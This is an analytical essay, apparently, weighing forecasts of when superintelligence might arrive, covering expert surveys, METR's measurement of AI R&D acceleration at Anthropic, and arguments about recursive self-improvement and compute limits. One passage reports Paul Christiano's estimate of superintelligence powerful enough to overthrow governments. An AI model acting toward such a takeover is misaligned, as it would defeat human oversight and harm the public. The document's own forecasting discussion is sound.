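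The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard pointed this out in November 2025, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and compared the question to forecasting an election. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might put the candidate's chance of winning at 80% or 90%, not 55%.

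The pseudonymous writer titotal calculated how this affects the numbers. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the weighted average, 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26%.

We can't infer how likely she thinks rapid progress is from her answer without knowing how accurate she expects the panel to be. If she answers 23% and has the same expectations of the panel as before, she gives rapid progress a 16% chance. The same answer means she gives it a 23% chance if she trusts the panel completely, but only 6% if she expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" when that is correct and 20% when it is wrong.

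Few panelists probably did this calculation. The question and its scenarios took three and a half pages to describe, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had answered a different question from the one the institute asked. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% may combine answers to different questions.

The institute asked experts to predict the panel's vote because the votes can be counted and the forecasts scored, even though people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind the panel, also argued that the question separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from his prediction of what his colleagues will conclude. titotal accepted that scoring is valuable but suggested asking for both the probability of the rapid scenario and a prediction of the vote. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed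 its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction did not address Bouchard's other objection, that panelists had no option for less progress than the slow scenario. Even in that scenario, AI can handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The scenarios may therefore have led people to treat a good deal of progress as the minimum. In December 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that a reliable general household robot would arrive in mid-2032, although the criteria there are more detailed. A member of the institute's team replied that "best match" also covers slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. If panelists disagree that much about what AI can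 already do, they will also mean different things by "rapid".

### Economists and other groups

Karger also led *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They used similar scenarios for 2030, and respondents gave their own probability for each.

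The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress. With moderate progress, AI could do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and driverless taxis could go anywhere a human driver can. That is still far short of superintelligence. Bouchard's objection to the choice of scenarios also applies here.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about AI's long-run effects on the economy mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Economists tend to predict modest growth. Even if AI progress is rapid, they expect annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, whereas the answers of Anthropic's staff implied 17.1% for 2030. An economist's low growth forecast is therefore poor evidence that he expects superintelligence to come late.

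### The chance by 2030

The published results allow a rough estimate of the probability each group puts on the years up to 2030. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, HLMI had a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the chance rises evenly between those years, it grows by two points a year and reaches 16% by 2030. Automation of all occupations had only a 10% chance by 2037, so about 5% by 2030. The LEAP panel figures below assume the probability is spread evenly from spring 2026 to the first published date. They are probably too high, since the chance in any one year is likely to start small and grow.

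| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | HLMI | About 16% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | About 5% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 7% or less |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 9% or less |
| Economists in the study by Karger and colleagues | Moderate or rapid progress | 61% |

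AI Impacts' 2024 round, with its earlier median, would probably give HLMI slightly more than 16%.

None of these milestones is superintelligence, and hardly any survey asks about it directly. The news site Cybernews did in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, about a fifth of them expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it would take more than 25. But 5.9%, or about six people, thought it already existed, which suggests that some respondents had something much weaker in mind. In the same poll, 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years. That is far more than the older surveys would suggest, but the poll was small and its definition of AGI required only the level of a well-trained person.

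The closest survey question comes from AI Impacts. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 60%. HLMI would have to arrive by 2028 to leave two years before the end of 2030, and the 2023 answers put the chance of that at about 12%. Multiplying 12% by 10% gives roughly a 1% chance of AI that capable by the end of 2030.

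In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the 10% senseless. He argued that by the time machines can do the last task better than people, they will already be far better at nearly everything else, so the gap between HLMI and vastly better AI should be about zero. His argument is strong for tasks such as mathematics, where computers have no natural limit, and weaker for tasks such as wiring a house, where there is little room to be vastly better. If he is right, the researchers' estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2030 should be close to their 16% for HLMI. It could be even higher, because a superintelligence doesn't need to be able to wire a house.

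Respondents disagreed about how much AI would speed up technological progress. AI Impacts asked them to judge the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 29% of researchers thought this argument likely to be right and 50% thought it unlikely, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2022 and 2023, the median answer was about even odds.

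## How do the forecasts of a date before 2030 reach it?

Forecasters who expect superintelligence before 2030 mostly accept the argument that progress would be far faster if AI did the research, and they usually estimate dates in three steps. First they extend a measured trend to estimate when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading company. Next they estimate how much this automated coder would speed up research, and how soon AI would also learn to choose good experiments. Then they model how long AI that does all the research would take to produce superintelligence.

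The AI Futures Project has published one of the most detailed forecasts of this kind, with dates for both the automated coder and superintelligence. Only the forecast's first step extends a trend that has been measured for several years. The later steps depend much more on judgement, at least until somebody measures how much AI is already speeding up AI research. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and its result is the main reason several forecasts moved in November.

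### Extending the time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so a model with a horizon of 2,000 hours would succeed half the time at a software project that takes a skilled person a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings.

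The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every seven months since 2019. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the medians for the current doubling time fell between those estimates, at four months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland.

| Time for each doubling | Seven doublings | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
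|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 20 months | Late 2027 |
| Four months | 28 months | Mid-2028 |
| Seven months | 49 months | Spring 2030 |

The three dates in the table all start from the same measurement, but the first and last are more than two years apart. The measurement is uncertain because METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, each date is one doubling time too late.

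A bigger problem is that nobody knows which horizon would be long enough. A company might not replace its engineers with a model that finishes year-long projects only half the time. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues call this a huge weakness of the method and add that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he requires from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

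Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will get shorter. The record 80% horizon in April was 1.5 hours. At a steady four months per doubling, it would reach a year's work only in the second half of 2029, but Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028, so he probably expected the trend to speed up. The usual argument for this is that a system able to finish one-year projects already has most of the skills it needs for two-year ones, whereas the step from one minute to two may take new skills. Lifland and colleagues accept that people disagree strongly on this point and that it can lead to vastly different predictions. (There is also a dispute about whether the trend holds outside METR's tidy test tasks, which Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, denies on the basis of data from real work at OpenAI and Google.)

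### Extending uplift instead

Because of these problems, the preferred trend in the August update was instead the coding uplift of software engineers at leading AI companies. An engineer who gets no help from AI has an uplift of 1x, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. The method assumes this contribution doubles at a steady rate.

If uplift is 1.5x today and an automated coder corresponds to 5x, AI's contribution has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the automated coder arrives in 15 months, and if each takes ten, it arrives in 30.

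Kokotajlo's actual values in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an automated coder at 20x. AI's contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The endpoint is still uncertain, but this matters much less than it did for time horizons. The AI Futures Project's full model puts the automated coder at 32x in its median case, which would delay the date by less than four months.

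The method is more sensitive to today's uplift and its growth, and much of the evidence for both comes from employees' reports about themselves. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. AI's contribution, the uplift above 1x, therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

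Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate by a constant factor, the estimated level is too high but the growth rate is still correct. For example, if staff always report twice the true contribution, the doubling time is right, and the automated coder arrives only one doubling later than the method predicts. The dates are badly wrong only if the exaggeration has been growing, which could happen if staff have become more excited about AI.

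Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects. Early in 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, or uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Neither estimate rules out zero effect. METR thought the true speed-up could be much higher, because some developers who found AI most useful stayed out of the experiment, and some participants withheld the tasks where it helped most. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. Starting from an uplift of 1.2x instead of 2x in August 2026 would move his date from May 2028 to about May 2029.

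The August update also extrapolated AI companies' revenue as a third method, and all three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the authors called somewhat encouraging. Their overall forecasts still differed widely. Assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not come before October 2070.

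### From faster coding to faster progress

An automated coder would speed up only part of AI research. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes her coding five times as fast, a ten-hour job takes six hours, so she works only about 1.7 times as fast overall. Her company's progress may speed up even less, because her experiments still have to wait for computing power.

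A report of faster work can refer to coding, to a researcher's whole output or to the progress of the models, and the three numbers can differ widely, as they do at Anthropic. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that, if each line of code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

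In October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported with the Mythos 5 model a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because they came from informal Slack polls that took staff little effort, and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

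What matters most for takeoff is the progress of the models.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models' scores.

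Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. Some of the staff disagreed.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic runs itself. The index combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

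When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, that would be a reason to trust the 1.9x figure less.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI mainly assisted them and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

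METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant ones. It was not confident in this finding, because its view had changed several times during the study as it learned more. METR's report includes a list of limits, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, both of which would exaggerate the speed-up. But the index has also sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

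Anthropic's own statements had sounded more cautious. In August, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI in its public risk report, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the private report's indicators. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5x or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, put it at about 1.7x. Most of the gap between that and METR's 1.9x comes from the unreleased models that METR added.

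These findings conflict less than they seem to. A factor of 1.9 fits both "about twice" and "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was also describing the effect of AI, whereas METR's headline figure includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than twice. METR nevertheless said that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

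### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion, quoted in Mother Jones, wrote that the report "is missing too much". Critics also questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their models, and Anthropic decides what METR's researchers may see.

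Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster and so worsen the risks. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

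His reason for secrecy is plausible but also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell whether the missing evidence would strengthen or weaken METR's conclusion. METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) had said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and crudely worded. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would be unlikely to write that. But an honest evaluator could still misread the data, and METR's own researchers disagreed about how to interpret much of what Anthropic withheld.

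### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts and named the report as their biggest reason for changing their minds. They concluded from it that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The model had also put full automation of coding later than the group's earlier work did, largely because it assumed, contrary to METR's finding, that AI would not speed up research much before then.

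Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland saying that his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. In the November update, all the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, which already matters because OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic later delayed its next training run.

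They arrived at 2027 in several ways.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Staff uplift | The productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI takes over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
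| Uplift per index point | Each new point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone is enough for explosive progress | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

All three methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, which could make their forecast dates too late. But the second also relies on staff reports that may be too optimistic.

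The agreement among these forecasts would be stronger evidence if their methods were independent, but most of them use METR's estimate, Anthropic's data about itself, or both. If Anthropic's progress is less unusual than METR thought, several of the dates would move later together. Suppose the true speed-up is 1.3x, the low figure that METR said would not surprise it, and AI causes 80% of it. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz, so most of the reason for moving the forecasts would disappear.

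The February 2027 date needs the most caution. To get it, the forecasters kept the existing model and discarded the simulations that did not match METR's estimate. That makes sense if the model is right and the world is on one of its faster paths. But the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a result, so it may be wrong, in which case the remaining simulations are a poor guide. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already matched a median researcher's research taste in September 2026, which is hard to verify. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later. They looked for faults in the model but could not reach strong conclusions.

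### From automated research to superintelligence

The November update concentrates on the superhuman AI researcher and on top-expert-dominating AI, both of which fall short of superintelligence. Getting from there to a date for superintelligence requires an estimate of takeoff. Davidson's simple model puts this last step at about a year, but only if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding enough software improvements to speed up its own progress even if the supply of computer chips stops growing.

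A rough calculation shows how a forecast can get from a twofold speed-up to superintelligence within a few years. Suppose that progress now runs at twice its old pace, and that the pace doubles again each time Anthropic makes what used to be two years' worth of progress. The first such stretch takes a year, the next six months, and the one after that three months. Even an endless series of these stretches would take only two years in total, ending in late 2028. The series would end in late 2027 if each doubling took one year's worth of progress, and in late 2030 if it took four.

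AI could be far beyond the best humans before physical limits stopped the doublings. But a small change to the calculation's assumptions would move the date past 2030. If each doubling of the pace needs twice as much progress as the one before, the doublings no longer get closer together and there is no explosion. METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing in 2026, but it could not measure how much progress the next doubling will need, which determines whether there is an explosion.

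Companies also have to train a new model before they can use most improvements. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so the delay may be only a month or two for each new version. A delay that short would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

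### Christiano and Cotra

Paul Christiano forecasts superintelligence itself. He helped invent the standard method for training AI on human feedback. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking for himself. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano describes AI that is "much better than humans at almost everything", which nearly matches the full definition of superintelligence.

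That is far higher than the roughly 1% by the end of 2030 that follows from the AI Impacts answers, though Christiano still thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive by November 2027. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that AI is starting to automate AI research, as it has already done with mathematics, and that much faster gains are likely within a year or two. The comparison with mathematics favours his argument because a computer can check a proof. It is harder to check whether an experiment was worth its cost, and a company may learn the answer only after training another model.

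Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing the result of a simple extrapolation, not giving a probability. After reading her colleagues' report, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. She agreed with the critics that the debate needs far more and better concrete evidence.

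METR, the AI Futures Project, Cotra and Christiano are not four independent confirmations. Lifland and his co-authors relied heavily on METR's report, and Cotra works at METR. Mother Jones reports that she and Christiano are married and that the people who most fear these risks form a small circle. It also says that even within this circle, most expect such extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

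### Signs from other companies

METR's study covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether the rest of the industry is speeding up, but there are some hints that it is. *2027*, a newsletter post by therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. The post also reports that OpenAI's system card of 17 November rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) confirms that OpenAI released the model and a system card, but the rating itself is secondhand.

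Even if the report is accurate, the rating is little evidence of when superintelligence will arrive. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules defined a "High" model as about as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. If that definition still applies, a model could be rated "High" while the company still needed its human engineers, so it could fall short of even an automated coder. The next level up, "Critical", required a superhuman research scientist or a large and sustained speed-up of progress.

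## What is the case that it will take longer?

Thirteen days after METR's report on Anthropic, OpenAI published a report on its own research, with much less dramatic results. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI puts the industry's pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's pace is about 17% faster than that, whereas METR found Anthropic moving about 90% faster than its own earlier pace.

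People who expect later dates can accept that AI helps with research. They can argue that AI is still unreliable at real work, that its help is too small to sustain an acceleration, that chips or electricity will run short, or that current methods lack something essential.

### How AI does on real research tasks

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a real job, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the work is good. A model's time horizon on METR's tasks could therefore be much longer than its horizon at work.

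In September, for the first edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had an AI system review the tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. The system estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam combined OpenAI's newer figures from November with similar ones from Google. He estimated an 80% horizon on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague instructions and broken tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a horizon 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

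Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would imply. The success rates in the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest a reason for the slower growth.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
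| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough calculations that assume success falls with task length along the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR fits to its own results. The 80% horizons are especially crude because they lie far outside the range of the two published success rates.

If the calculation is roughly right, agents have become much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but hardly better at finishing short ones reliably. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than the AI Futures Project assumed in April. The 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter in seven months. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that AI will soon work unsupervised than against the idea that it is improving quickly.

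The data have other limits. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks to avoid delegating. METR bases its task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, and Naam accepts that someone who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. That would cut a 33-fold gap to about threefold, or less than seven months of progress if horizons double every four months. Naam had almost no data from Anthropic, the company whose speed-up started the argument.

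Forecasters who expect early dates can reply that an unreliable agent may still be very useful. OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024.

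An agent's usefulness depends on the job. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks complete can still need substantial correction. If all of these jobs are necessary, the ones AI does badly will increasingly limit how fast research moves.

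### Whether AI's help can sustain an acceleration

For AI to keep speeding up its own development, each gain in capability must raise research output by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quantify this condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asking whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and computing power.

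They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model gains about one point when its training becomes 15% more efficient, meaning that the same computing power goes that much further. Efficiency has roughly tripled every year, but so has research effort, so each 1% gain in efficiency has required about 1% more effort just to keep up the pace. The condition is then:

**rise in research productivity from one more index point > 15%**

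Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers, while Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold uplift. That is about 9% for each of the 16 points, well short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They add that research output rises less than staff productivity because research also needs computing power.

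A loop this weak could still make a large difference. Nine is 60% of 15, so suppose that each round of progress leads to another round 60% as large. Ten points of progress would lead to six more, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of 25. AI would have multiplied progress by 2.5, but the extra gains would shrink toward zero unless companies kept adding people and chips. METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast could therefore be right even if the loop cannot sustain itself.

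The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a newer estimate of a tenfold annual gain. At that rate, each 1% gain in efficiency has required only about 0.5% more research effort, so the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% a point already exceeds it. But the threshold could also be higher than 15%, because research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

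The November evidence is most useful for judging how much the newest models add. If Anthropic's staff are twice as productive with the best internal model as they were with Mythos 5, that model would pass the 15% test as long as it is less than about five index points better than Mythos 5. But METR gave very little weight to the staff's reports of this gain. OpenAI's researchers ran agents for 11 times as long in October as in May, yet the company is improving on the index only slightly faster than the industry. The benefit may not have appeared yet, because research done in October affects only later models.

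Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration but left open how much AI contributed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data or experiments. I think the November evidence makes it more likely that the loop is close to the threshold, but it doesn't show that the loop has crossed it.

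Even a loop that crosses the threshold might not stay above it. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve without limit, and half from one that it cannot improve at all, training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think a speed-up is more likely in tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding, than in a broad range of work. AI could then become superhuman at optimising algorithms without becoming a superintelligence.

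*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. METR tested something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, people had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models an already fast version from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small improvements. Newer models may do better, but the result shows how AI can be very good at coding without finding much that experts have missed.

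Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another member of the group, are less sceptical than this might suggest. In a note that METR (2026) published in July with an earlier version of the paper, they called their calibration "very loose". They did not find the evidence for any possible bottleneck overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Chips, power and time for experiments

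A company with a million automated researchers would still need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If better AI produces many more ideas but the company can't run many more experiments, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested. Nobody knows how far better research can make up for limited computing power. Whitfill and a colleague tried to estimate this from past data, but their results were inconclusive.

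In addition, some improvements in algorithms help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only when the company has enough computing power to exploit them. In that case, if computing power stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, however much the algorithms improved.

The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by nearly 120. Even if computing became ten times cheaper over that period, spending would have to rise twelvefold. Companies would also need enough electricity and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use and which comes almost entirely from three manufacturers. Local opposition is already a problem, with at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Eventually,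 total economic output would limit spending.

These limits are stronger evidence against some early dates than others. METR found no significant bottleneck for Anthropic over the next 12 months, although it was not confident in that finding. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, companies may never have to spend twelve times as much. If it doesn't, slower growth in computing power could make superintelligence in 2029 or 2030 less likely than a simple extrapolation suggests. Better AI would also bring companies more revenue to spend on chips, but a new power plant or memory factory takes years to build.

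Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. He has argued that some recent gains came from expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds, and that companies are running out of room to expand it at little extra cost. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for training, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large.

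The best reply is that companies may have found gains elsewhere. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text about as well as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, but that OpenAI's models have improved rapidly since GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that this pattern comes from how OpenAI measured the results. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

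Even if the improvement is real, AI may not have caused it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. If computing power was the main cause, Ord's concern about cost still applies.

### Whether current methods lack something

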